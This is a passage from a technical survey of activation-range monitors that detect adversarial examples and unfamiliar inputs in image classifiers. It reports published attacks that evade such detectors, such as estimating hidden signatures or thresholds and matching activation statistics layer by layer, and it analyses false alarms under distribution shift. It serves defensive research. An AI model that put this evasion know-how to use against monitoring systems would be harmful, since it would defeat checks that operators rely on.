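An operator can limit queries or watch for suspicious patterns. The halving search sets off the alarm about half the time. At a false positive rate of 1%, five alarms in ten independent ordinary inputs would happen about once in 40 million tries. A patient attacker could instead creep up from zero in steps of 0.01 and cause only one alarm, but that could take 1,000 queries for a single threshold. Sending alarms only to the operator helps too, unless the system's response gives them away, as it does when a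 phone suddenly asks for a passcode. A bank's server can enforce limits like these much more easily than a camera on the attacker's own desk. (Locking a device after several alarms also lets someone disable it by causing false alarms on purpose.)

The Taboo Trap's main defense against white-box attacks is to change the key. A new key makes old measurements useless, but the developer has to retrain the network, while an attacker who gets the new weights only has to run some ordinary images through the network to measure the ranges again. Changing keys therefore works best if the attacker can't get the new weights, just as Sitatapatra's keys protect only the devices that the attacker doesn't hold.

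### Ten detectors in 2017

An early detection paper, *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017), argued that adversarial examples inherently follow a different distribution from ordinary training images. For the attacks that existed then, 50 misclassified examples per class were enough to detect the difference.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested that assumption on ten detectors from seven papers. They first ran an attack that ignored the detector, then wrote a new attack objective to evade the detectors that still worked. The table gives detection rates for the first attack and the extra change, measured as straight-line distance, needed to evade each detector. Principal components are the directions in which a set of images, or of activations, varies most.

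| What the detector uses | Attack that ignores it | Attack that targets it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output class for adversarial examples | 98.5% detected (MNIST) | Always succeeds, 10% larger change |
| Second network that reads the image | 98% detected (MNIST) | Always succeeds, 13% larger change |
| Second network that reads hidden layers | 81% detected, 28% false positives (CIFAR-10) | Succeeds, 34% larger change |
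| Image's minor principal components | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds by changing only the main components |
| Classifier limited to main components | No separate figure | Easier to fool than most ordinary convolutional networks |
| Principal components of hidden layers | 62% detected, 37% false positives (MNIST) | Unnecessary |
| Statistical comparison of two image sets | No detection with 10,000 images (CIFAR-10) | Unnecessary |
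| Density of last-hidden-layer activations | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on MNIST, 86% larger change |
| Disagreement under random dropout | 75% detected (MNIST), 95% (CIFAR-10) | 98% success, 80% larger change on MNIST, about five times larger on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring before classification | 80% of barely misclassified examples stopped | Succeeds with no larger change |

The detectors most similar to the Taboo Trap are those that use hidden activations. The detector with a second network caught 99% of simple attacks but only 81% of a stronger attack's adversarial examples, with many false alarms, and it failed completely when Carlini and Wagner targeted it. The density detector flags an image if few training images produce similar activations in the last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial example scored as more typical than the original image 80% of the time.

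Carlini and Wagner also tested how much it helps to keep a detector's settings secret. They trained two copies of the hidden-layer detector on separate halves of the data and attacked one copy using access only to the other. Up to 98% of the adversarial examples worked. Against the density detector on MNIST, an attacker who had only 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used, did as well as one who knew everything. This is good evidence that an attacker with ordinary data doesn't need to know a detector's settings.

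The detector based on dropout, which switches off random units, did best. It runs the network many times and flags an image if the answers disagree. An attacker has to find a change that works for nearly every random version, which is almost as hard as finding one that transfers to an unknown network. On CIFAR-10, the necessary changes were still too small to see. Even so, the result suggests that variation between networks is a better basis for a defence than a fixed test. This is closer to Sitatapatra's approach than to the original Taboo Trap's.

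Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from ordinary images. One supposed sign came from MNIST itself. The pixels around the edge of its images are nearly always zero, and standard attacks make them slightly positive. A detector could easily catch this, but an attacker could avoid detection by leaving those pixels unchanged. A similar effect may have helped the Taboo Trap's f₂, which used only the first layer and caught 97% of large FGSM changes to digits.

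### Trapdoors

A trapdoor detector is designed to control which adversarial examples an attacker finds. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) train a network to assign a chosen label to any image that contains a certain faint pattern, such as five small squares. The pattern makes that label easy to reach, and an attacker who follows the gradient will probably exploit it.

The developer runs many images with the pattern through the network and averages their activations just before the softmax. The resulting list of numbers is the trapdoor's signature. The detector flags a new input if the cosine similarity between its activations and the signature is above a threshold. This similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Unlike the Taboo Trap, which flags departures from the behaviour it trains the network to show on ordinary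 inputs, a trapdoor makes attacks predictable so that the detector can flag anything that resembles them.

Shan and colleagues protected every label in four networks, including one that recognises 1,283 faces. At a false positive rate of 5%, they detected at least 94% of adversarial examples from six standard attacks. The protection lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most about one percentage point. They also tested an attacker who trains a substitute by querying the protected network. On traffic signs, the substitute inherited the trapdoor, and the detector caught over 95% of the adversarial examples made on it.

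After a conference accepted Shan and colleagues' paper, Nicholas Carlini offered to attack their system, and the whole job took him two and a half hours. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) reports the detector's AUC, the probability that it rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random ordinary input. Guessing gives 0.5. Carlini first minimized a simple weighted sum of the two objectives, fooling the classifier and evading the detector, which reduced the AUC to 0.46. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini couldn't explain the difference. An improved attack that alternated between the objectives reduced the AUC to 0.02, so the detector nearly always rated adversarial examples as less suspicious than ordinary images. At a false positive rate of 10%, it detected none of them.

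Keeping the signature secret didn't protect the detector, because Carlini could estimate the signature by attacking many images and averaging the resulting activations. This worked because the design relies on standard attacks producing activations close to the signature. The Taboo Trap has a similar weakness, but with ordinary inputs instead of adversarial ones. Their activations have to stay inside the ranges, so an attacker can learn the ranges from them.

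Shan and colleagues responded by adding more trapdoors and by comparing only a random sample of activations, which the defender can change with almost no effort. On MNIST, an attacker who knew the signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the basic system and about 40% of the time when the detector used a random 5% of the activations. They described these results as preliminary.

Bryniarski and colleagues then attacked trapdoors and three other detectors. For trapdoors, they used this kind of random sampling on the pre-trained networks that Shan and colleagues had released. The table gives the share of attacks that produced a chosen wrong label without raising an alarm, at a false positive rate of 5%. The figures from Bryniarski and colleagues are for the better of their two methods.

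| Detector | Earlier success rate | New attack, ε = 0.01 | New attack, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoors | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Second network that reads dense-layer activations | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Comparison with a transformed copy of the classifier | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Statistics of neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% |

None of the four detectors offered any protection at ε = 0.031, the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. The detector that reads activations did somewhat better at ε = 0.01, so the extra constraint made some attacks impossible, or at least harder to find, when perturbations had to be small. The earlier success rates came from attacks that now look too weak.

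### The Statistical Indistinguishability Attack

Each of these attacks needs an objective written for one detector. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, designed a general one, the Statistical Indistinguishability Attack (SIA), which makes hidden activations look ordinary without reference to any particular test. It minimises

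γ Σ MMDᵢ(ordinary images, altered images) + Σ L(altered image, chosen wrong label)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how different two sets of activations are. The first sum covers every layer i. The constant γ sets how much weight is given to keeping activations similar to those of ordinary images, relative to changing the label. Kaya and colleagues altered 250 images at a time and compared them with ordinary images that the network assigns to the same labels.

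The attack had to match every layer to avoid detection. When it matched only layer 5 of a CIFAR-10 network, a statistical test on sets of 100 images detected it 3% of the time at layer 5 but 100% of the time at layer 14. A range detector that monitors many layers would therefore stop an attacker who matches only one of them. When the attack matched all layers, 97% of the altered images got the chosen wrong label, and the test detected the attack 0% to 3% of the time at each layer, no more often than it raised false alarms.

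Kaya and colleagues report that SIA brought five published detectors down to "near chance levels". One of them, SAMMD, tests whole sets of images. It caught standard attacks every time with 50 examples, but it detected SIA only 6% of the time with 300 and 78% of the time with 2,000, which is more examples than most defenders would collect. The other four judge single images. The table gives their false positive rates when they catch 95% of adversarial examples. Random guessing would have a rate of 95%.

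| Detector | What it measures | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | How common the last hidden layer's activations are | 40% | 95% |
| I-Defender | How well those activations fit the predicted class | 34% | 92% |
| Odds | How the logits respond to added noise | 56% | 88% |
| JTLA | Similarity to ordinary images at each layer | 83% | 90% |

Only the density detector fell to chance, but none of the others would be usable either. The Odds detector had reportedly detected 99% of adversarial examples at a false positive rate of 1%, and *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) had already proposed an attack on it that imitates logits. JTLA performed poorly even against PGD, so SIA explains little of its failure.

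Kaya and colleagues also attacked ReAct, which detects unfamiliar kinds of images and, like the range-restriction method, limits activations, capping those of the last hidden layer. When ReAct was set to recognise 95% of house-number photographs as foreign to a CIFAR-10 network, its false positive rate was 19%. After SIA altered the photographs by at most 0.01 per pixel, the false positive rate at the same detection rate rose to 95%.

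SIA is much weaker against an unknown network. When Kaya and colleagues made examples on one ResNet-50 and sent them to another, only 46% succeeded, and the test at the most sensitive layer detected sets of 100 examples 84% of the time. With full access to the target, 97% succeeded and the test detected the sets 3% of the time. This supports the idea behind Sitatapatra, at least where the attacker can't get the target's weights. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist attacks, also helped. Against a network trained this way, SIA succeeded 42% of the time at ε = 0.03, and SAMMD detected sets of 300 examples 37% of the time.

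None of these attacks targeted the Taboo Trap, Sitatapatra or CTT. SIA makes a set of images look ordinary as a whole, but activations in individual images could still exceed a threshold, so it might need the explicit penalty described earlier. The case against the Taboo Trap family is based on its designers' concessions about white-box and iterative attacks, the general argument, and the failure of similar detectors.

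### Detection is about as hard as classification

Tramèr proved that a detector for changes up to ε can be turned into a slow classifier for changes up to ε/2, and that a classifier for changes up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector for changes up to ε. The theorem doesn't depend on any particular attack. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

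A robust classifier can be turned into a detector that labels an input, searches everything within ε/2 of it, and rejects the input if anything nearby has a different label. Suppose an attacker has moved an image by ε and the detector accepts it with a wrong label. Then every input within ε/2 of the altered image has the same wrong label, including the point halfway back to the original. But that point is also within ε/2 of the original, where the robust classifier is always right, so the attack can't exist. The detector has a high false positive rate because it also rejects ordinary images close to a decision boundary.

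Results with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern closely. In Tramèr's comparison, the certified detector mentioned earlier (37% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255) nearly matches a classifier with 39% certified accuracy at 4/255. Letting a system reject inputs seems to do little more than double the size of attack it can handle.

The theorem also helps identify weak tests. JTLA's developers ran an adaptive attack and reported missing at most 5% of adversarial digits at a false positive rate of 20%. But they allowed changes larger than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit of another class. Within that limit, an attacker could replace a 3 with a real 8, which no detector could recognise as an attack, so their attack must have missed perturbations that were easy to find.

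The same check can be applied to the Taboo Trap. On ResNet18, it missed 6% of PGD examples at ε = 0.07, with a stated false positive rate of up to 1% and an ordinary error rate of 5%. If PGD were the worst possible attack, the system would handle at least 88% of images correctly. By Tramèr's theorem, the system could then be converted into a classifier with 88% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.035, or about 9/255. The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison reaches 75.28% at the slightly easier limit of 8/255.

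The slow classifier could conceivably be that good, but Tramèr doubts that extra computation at test time could achieve so much. Adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10's training images, but this doesn't carry over to new images. It is much more likely that some perturbations at ε = 0.07 fool ResNet18, stay inside its ranges and lie where standard PGD doesn't search.

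## Range monitors that record activations without retraining

A developer can also monitor a network's activations without retraining the network or changing its outputs. They run the training data through the trained network and record each unit's lowest and highest activation. The monitor then raises a warning when a new input pushes a unit outside its recorded range.

Most researchers who build range monitors worry more about unfamiliar inputs than about attackers. A classifier can only output labels it has learned, so it may label a scooter as a car if its training data contained no scooters. According to Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, two groups came up with range monitoring independently at about the same time. One of them wanted to prove that the later layers of a network never produce a dangerous output.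 Such a proof is much easier if it only has to cover activations inside known ranges, and the monitor then checks that each input's activations stay inside them.

### Two units and one class

The table uses five points from *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021). Suppose they are the activations of two units on five training images of the same class.

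| Training image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| E | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The recorded ranges are 0.1 to 1.0 for unit 1 and 0.2 to 1.0 for unit 2. On a graph with one axis per unit, these ranges form a rectangle. Researchers call this region a box, regardless of the number of units. An input with activations of 0.5 and 1.3 is outside the box, so the monitor raises a warning. An input with activations of 0.9 and 0.9 is inside, so the monitor accepts it, even though no training image makes both units high at once.

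Most of the box is empty because the images form two groups. A box around A, B and C spans 0.1 to 0.2 in the first dimension and 0.5 to 1.0 in the second. A box around D and E spans 0.6 to 1.0 in the first and 0.2 to 0.3 in the second. Together they cover an eighth of the original area, and the input at (0.9, 0.9) is now outside both.

Tighter boxes also cause more false alarms. An ordinary image with activations of 0.25 and 0.7 is close to image C but just outside its box. Developers can reduce false alarms by adding a margin. Extending this box by 0.1 on every side would include the image.

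### On/off patterns

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that records only whether each activation is above zero, so each image produces a pattern of ones and zeros in the monitored layer. For each class, the monitor stores the patterns of all correctly classified training images. When the network assigns a new input to a class, the monitor checks whether the input's pattern is among those stored for that class.

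The monitor can accept patterns within a small Hamming distance of a stored one. Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two patterns differ, so 0110 and 0100 have a distance of 1. With a tolerance of 2, the monitor accepts any pattern that differs from a stored one in at most two positions.

Every activation in the five-image example is above zero, so this example uses a cut-off of 0.4 instead of zero. Images A, B and C produce the pattern 01, and D and E produce 10. The input at 0.9 and 0.9 produces 11, a new pattern, so the monitor flags it without needing separate boxes. But it accepts an input with activations of 0.1 and 50, because the pattern is still 01. With a tolerance of 1, this small monitor would accept every input, because all four possible patterns are within one change of a stored pattern.

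Cheng and colleagues monitored 40 units in a digit classifier, and 21 units in a traffic-sign classifier for the stop-sign class only.

| Data | Tolerance | Images flagged | Share of flagged images that were misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| MNIST | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Stop signs | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
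| Stop signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Stop signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

A higher tolerance makes each warning more likely to indicate a real error, but the monitor misses more errors. The digit classifier mislabelled 1.19% of the images. The monitor flagged about 69% of those errors with no tolerance, but only about 16% with a tolerance of 2. The stop-sign percentages are consistent with a test of only 240 images. If so, the 54.54% comes from six errors among 11 warnings.

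Cheng and colleagues stored the patterns in binary decision diagrams, which represent sets of patterns compactly but in practice can handle only around 200 units. Later researchers avoided this limit by storing the patterns as plain arrays and comparing them in parallel on a graphics processor.

### Boxes for each class

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, kept the sizes of the activations. For each class, they collected the activations of correctly classified training images in one or more late layers, sorted them into groups of nearby points, and put a box around each group. Their algorithm adds groups until another one would make the groups only slightly tighter. The monitor checks a new input only against the boxes for the label that the network chose, and accepts it if its activations fall inside one of those boxes at every monitored layer.

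Because the boxes depend on the label, they could catch some attacks that a single threshold per layer would miss. If an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the network labels it a truck, the picture's activations have to fit a truck box to avoid detection, not just stay within the range for ordinary images.

In their main experiment, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, then tested the monitors on all the classes, including those left out of training. Rejecting inputs with a low softmax probability worked poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes, because the network often assigned unfamiliar objects to one of those classes with near certainty. Monitoring more layers produced more warnings, most of them correct.

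The boxes were also faster to check. Checking 10,000 MNIST images took about 2 seconds with boxes in four layers, compared with 17 seconds with on/off patterns in one layer. Creating the boxes took 8 seconds, compared with 48 for the patterns, but that excludes about 159 seconds spent sorting the activations into groups. With 84 units, the on/off method ran out of memory on a computer with 8 GB.

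Henzinger and colleagues simulated having enough data by also recording the test images of the known classes. This necessarily eliminated the false alarms, because a monitor never flags an input it has recorded. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many images a developer needs in practice.

As with CTT's bounds, a new image exceeds each recorded maximum with a probability of at most 1/(N + 1). One box with upper limits on 84 units could therefore have a false positive rate of up to 8.4% with 1,000 images and 1.4% with 6,000. Splitting the images into groups leaves fewer for each box. The real rate could also be higher, because a network usually fits its training images better than new ones, so the training activations may not be typical. The traffic-sign data had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, and Henzinger and colleagues had to use coarser groups and enlarge the boxes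 by 10%.

### Measuring how tight the boxes are

Wu and colleagues developed resolution boxes to help choose the number of groups. They divide the single large box into a grid, with as many intervals along each axis as there are training images, and count the cells that the smaller boxes touch. In the five-image example, the grid has 25 cells. The box around A, B and C touches four and the box around D and E touches three, so the coverage is 7/25, or 28%. This is more than the 12.5% of the area that the boxes actually cover, because a cell counts in full even if a box covers only part of it.

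They also build boxes around training images that the network misclassified. The monitor accepts an input that falls only in a box for correct answers, reports "uncertainty" if it also falls in a box for errors, and rejects everything else. Frequent "uncertainty" reports mean either that the boxes are too large or that the network doesn't separate the classes well.

To test the monitors, Wu and colleagues gave a digit classifier 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. The monitors raised few false alarms, but many pictures of clothing landed inside the digit boxes. Using more and smaller groups caught more of these pictures, but a group with only one image produces a box that almost no other image falls inside. The best layer to monitor was the output layer for the digit classifier and the fourth from last for a clothing classifier. Wu and colleagues found no general rule for choosing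 the layer.

### Unfamiliar inputs, errors and attacks

A network can classify an unfamiliar input correctly and misclassify a familiar one. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, therefore argue that developers should judge a monitor by how many of the network's errors it catches. They calculated that, even when the unfamiliar inputs came from entirely new classes, a perfect detector of such inputs would miss more than 7% of the errors in most cases, because networks also misclassify familiar images.

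Guérin and colleagues then tested a simple box monitor in 54 scenarios, with new classes, altered images and attacks by FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. On average, it caught 75% of the errors, and 68% of its warnings were correct. A far larger share of the warnings would be false in normal use, where errors are much rarer. Leaving misclassified training images out of the boxes raised the share of errors caught to 77% without changing the share of correct warnings. One of their networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but even a few outliers can make a box much larger.

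Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, report much worse results against attacks. Their version of the box monitor compressed the activations of 128 units into two numbers. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 84% of FGSM examples but also 92% of ordinary images, and on traffic signs it flagged everything. That 92% is hard to reconcile with another of their tests, in which adding the monitor lowered a score for correct answers on ordinary images only from 0.74 to 0.61. The monitor's settings may have differed between tests. None of these attacks tried to evade the monitor.

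### Tolerating several violations

One violation is weak evidence when a monitor checks many units. Suppose it checks 100 units, and each is out of range on 0.3% of ordinary inputs. If the violations are independent, about 26% of ordinary inputs have at least one, but only about 0.35% have more than two.

Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a rule of this kind used by Hashemi and colleagues (2021). Each unit's range is its average activation plus or minus a set number of standard deviations, and the monitor raises the alarm only if the number of units outside their ranges exceeds a limit. With a limit of two, an attacker can push two units any distance out of range without raising the alarm. Real activations also tend to rise and fall together, so the rule probably removes fewer false alarms than in the calculation.

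Counting also produces a score with a threshold that developers can adjust. Box monitors and on/off patterns only report whether an input is inside or outside, and *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2020) calls them "purely qualitative". *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) left the box monitor out of an AUC comparison because that monitor has no single threshold to vary.

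### RangeAD

Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026), in *RangeAD*, apply the counting idea to thousands of units. For each unit, they record an interval between two quantiles of its activations on ordinary data:

I = [Q(σ), Q(1 − σ)]

With σ = 1%, the interval leaves out the lowest 1% and the highest 1% of the recorded activations, so a few outliers can't widen it. The anomaly score of a new input is the number of units whose activations fall outside their intervals, regardless of how far outside they fall.

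Each unit is out of range on 2% of the recorded inputs, so if the monitor watches 2,000 units, an ordinary input has about 40 violations. The Taboo Trap's rule, where one violation is enough, would flag almost every input. Hinkamp and colleagues suggest a threshold such as 10% of the units, which is 200 here. An attacker's input could then have four times the usual number of violations without being flagged.

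The RangeAD experiments used 12 tabular datasets, each with several normal classes and at least 30 features. The classifiers were small, with 100, 500 or 1,000 units per hidden layer, and RangeAD recorded the pre-ReLU activations of two layers. Its average AUC was at least 0.79 for all three sizes, compared with 0.76 for an autoencoder, the best of the other methods. RangeAD took about 2 milliseconds to score a test set, and the fastest other method took 3.7. RangeAD's time excludes running the classifier, which is reasonable if the system has to run it anyway.

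Hinkamp and colleagues tested images with a large classifier trained on ImageNet, recording the ranges of 17,664 units. The ordinary test images came from ten ImageNet classes, and the foreign ones were astronomy photographs and optical illusions involving animals. The table gives the AUC for each method, with σ = 1% for RangeAD. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags points that are isolated after only a few splits, and DeepSVDD trains a network to map ordinary data close to a central point.

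| Foreign images | RangeAD | Isolation forest | Autoencoder | DeepSVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical illusions | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.947 | 0.883 |
| Astronomy | 0.963 | 0.498 | 0.186 | 0.676 |
| Both | 0.971 | 0.660 | 0.427 | 0.683 |

Most of RangeAD's lead on the combined set comes from the astronomy photographs. The autoencoder scored them as more normal than ordinary images, probably because a mostly black picture is easy to copy. The comparison also favours RangeAD because Hinkamp and colleagues gave the autoencoder and DeepSVDD only a tenth of the data, for lack of memory, and because some of the "ordinary" test images were probably among those used to train the classifier.

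On the tabular data, RangeAD beat almost all the other methods even when the classifier had random weights, and training the classifier improved it further. Much of the signal therefore comes from the inputs being unusual rather than from what the classifier learned about its task. In another test, setting the limits beyond the lowest and highest recorded activations gave the fewest false alarms but an AUC of at most 0.76, compared with nearly 0.8 for limits set at quantiles.

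Hinkamp and colleagues didn't test RangeAD on adversarial examples or on covariate shift within known classes. Every anomaly in their tests came from a different source or an extra class, such as gunshots among recordings of city noise. An astronomy photograph differs from a picture of a dog in almost every pixel and can disturb thousands of units, while an attacker changes each pixel as little as possible. A high AUC on astronomy photographs is therefore little evidence that RangeAD would detect attacks.

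### What retraining adds

In the earlier example with five training images, the layer maxima ran from 3.1 to 6.0 before retraining. A monitor that records this range has to set its upper limit at 6.0 to accept all five images. The Taboo Trap sets the limit at 3.1 and retrains the network until the images fit. An attack that raises the maximum to 5 would stay below the monitor's limit but could exceed the Taboo Trap's, unless retraining lowers the activations of adversarial examples as much as those of the training images.

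It is unclear how much sensitivity retraining adds in practice. CTT-lite, which trains only for low activations on ordinary inputs, caught about 1% of adversarial digits from most attacks, so retraining doesn't guarantee a useful detector. The original Taboo Trap did much better against PGD, but Shumailov and colleagues compared it with MagNet and SafetyNet, not with ranges recorded from the same networks before retraining. The latter comparison would show how much of the detection rate comes from retraining.

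Recorded ranges may even be more sensitive for some units, because each unit has its own limits. If a unit normally peaks at 0.5, a box monitor would flag it as soon as it passed that value, whereas the Taboo Trap lets it rise to the threshold for the whole layer. Separate limits need more memory, since each box stores two numbers per unit instead of one number per layer, but the amount is still small.

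Retraining also requires the training data, computing power and a check that accuracy hasn't dropped. A developer who buys a trained network may have only the weights and some ordinary images, which are enough to record ranges. If the ranges are too narrow, the developer can widen them by running more images through the network.

Recorded ranges are easier for an attacker with the weights to evade than the Taboo Trap's trained ranges. Such an attacker can estimate the Taboo Trap's hidden thresholds by running ordinary images through the network, which is also how a developer builds a range monitor. Retraining with different keys can at least produce networks that respond differently to the same adversarial example. Recording different units on identical copies of a network changes only which inputs raise the alarm, so an adversarial example that fools one copy fools them all.

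The same signal also means different things in the two kinds of detector. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka take a new pattern to mean that the training data don't support the network's decision, and frequent new patterns suggest that the network needs updating. Shumailov and colleagues treat an activation above its threshold as a sign of an adversarial example. A scooter and a maliciously altered car could both push the same unit over its limit, but the developer should respond to the scooter by collecting more pictures of scooters, and to the altered car by looking for an attacker.

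## False alarms when ordinary inputs change

Covariate shift, such as a traffic camera's pictures darkening at dusk, can push activations out of their ranges without any attack. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, traces such shifts to sensor failures and to changes in outside conditions or the surroundings. Developers set activation ranges using training data, and even CTT's guarantee assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution. When they don't, the false positive rate measured before deployment no longer applies.

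### Why a small shift has a large effect

Suppose a detector gives each input a single alarm score, and the scores of ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With a threshold of T, the false positive rate is

FPR = 1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above the mean. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If dusk raises every score by half a standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations above the new mean, and the false positive rate rises to 3.4%. A shift of one standard deviation raises it to 9.2%.

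The same shift has a smaller proportional effect in the middle of the distribution. Raising every score by half a standard deviation increases the share above the old average from 50% to 69%, which is 1.4 times as many inputs. But few inputs start above the threshold and many are just below it, so the share that sets off the alarm more than triples. If the scores instead vary 20% more around the same mean, the false positive rate rises from 1% to 2.6%.

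Stricter thresholds are further out in the tail, and a shift multiplies their false positive rates by more:

| Original false positive rate | After a shift of 0.5 standard deviations | After a shift of 1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 1.8% |
| 0.001% | 0.0083% | 0.055% |

Real activations don't follow a normal distribution exactly. ReLU sets many of them to zero, and large values may be more common than a normal distribution predicts. How much a shift raises the false alarm rate depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. With an exponential distribution, for example, a shift of one standard deviation multiplies the rate by 2.7 wherever the threshold is.

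### Many units at once

The Taboo Trap flags an input if any monitored activation exceeds its threshold. If each of n units exceeds its threshold on a share p of ordinary inputs, and the units are independent, the detector's false positive rate is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 units and p = 0.001%, the rate is about 1%.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applies this formula to monitors that check a language model several times during one task. If each check has a 5% false positive rate, ten checks give a 40% rate per task. Gao also notes that without independence, the combined rate can be anywhere from p to np. For the 1,000 units, that range is 0.001% to 1%, so independence is close to the worst case here.

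To keep the combined false-alarm rate at 1%, each unit needs a very strict threshold, which makes the detector more sensitive to a shift. If every unit's activations rise by one standard deviation, each unit's rate goes from 0.001% to 0.055%, and the detector's rate goes from 1% to 42%. The same shift would raise the rate of a detector with a single score from 1% to 9.2%. If half the units rise and the other half fall, the detector's rate still reaches 24%, because low activations in some units don't cancel alarms from others.

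### How many alarms are real

Suppose that one input in 10,000 is an attack and the detector catches 90% of attacks. In a million inputs, it catches 90 of the 100 attacks. The number of false alarms depends on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 3.4% | about 34,000 | 0.3% |
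| 9.2% | about 92,000 | 0.1% |
| 42% | about 420,000 | 0.02% |

(The shift might also raise the scores of attacks and so improve detection, but even perfect detection would add only ten real alarms.)

More than 99% of the alarms are false even before the shift. For half of them to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one false alarm in 11,000 ordinary inputs. A detector with a single normally distributed score could start at that rate, but if the scores shifted by one standard deviation, the rate would rise to 0.3% and only one alarm in 35 would be real.

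### Does retraining make it worse?

Retraining a network to fit tight ranges may make it more prone to these false alarms. In the earlier example with five training images, the layer maxima after retraining ran from 2.6 to 3.0, and the threshold was 3.1. If brighter weather raises every activation by 20%, the maxima run from 3.12 to 3.6, and all five images set off the alarm. Before retraining, the monitor's recorded range had an upper limit of 6.0, and the same 20% rise would push only one image above it.

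The penalty used in retraining explains the difference. It falls to zero as soon as an activation is below its threshold, so it stops pushing the activation lower. Many ordinary images may end up with activations just below the threshold, where a small rise is enough to cause an alarm. CTT's extra losses could add to the problem, because they seem to favour units that react strongly to small changes in the input. Such units may also react strongly to harmless changes, which can be large. If the light halves, a pixel value of 0.8 falls by 0.4, nearly 13 times the usual attack limit of 8/255.

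This is an inference, and the tests described so far don't settle it. Retraining might instead produce a network whose activations change less with the weather. An experiment could settle the question by comparing false positive rates on foggy or darkened images before and after retraining, with thresholds set so that both networks have the same rate on clear images.

### Tests on altered images

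CIFAR-10-C suits such an experiment because it contains CIFAR-10 images altered with noise, blur, snow, fog, changes in brightness and other effects. Ferreira and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a box monitor. In the tests with rotation, heavy snow and heavy fog, the monitor flagged every CIFAR-10 image, altered or not. Its false positive rate was already 100% on unaltered images, so these tests can't show how much snow or fog would have raised it.

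Other kinds of detector give mixed results. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) describes detectors that reconstruct each image and flag those they reconstruct poorly. They flagged almost all the altered digits in the Corrupted MNIST dataset, which people seem to read easily. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports 96.43% detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with random noise, and concludes that its detector doesn't mistake natural alterations for attacks, but this result covers only one type of noise. Random noise is probably an easy case for a range detector because its effects on a unit's sum mostly cancel out, whereas fog and darkness change many neighbouring pixels in the same direction.

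Researchers disagree about whether such alarms are errors. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detectors of unfamiliar images, counts a blurry dog as an ordinary image because a classifier should still recognise it as a dog. Ferreira and colleagues count an alarm on a snowy image as a correct detection. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) separates two aims. A detector of new classes should accept every altered image of a known class. A detector of classification errors should accept only those that the classifier labels correctly, so an alarm on a foggy picture of a truck would be useful if the classifier calls it a ship.

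Many existing detectors don't meet either standard. In the *ImageNet-OOD* tests, all the detectors reacted to covariate shift. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that leading detectors rely on such shifts even though they are meant to find new classes. Standard tests hide this weakness when the images from new classes also differ from the ordinary ones in style or lighting.

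### A monitor on a race track

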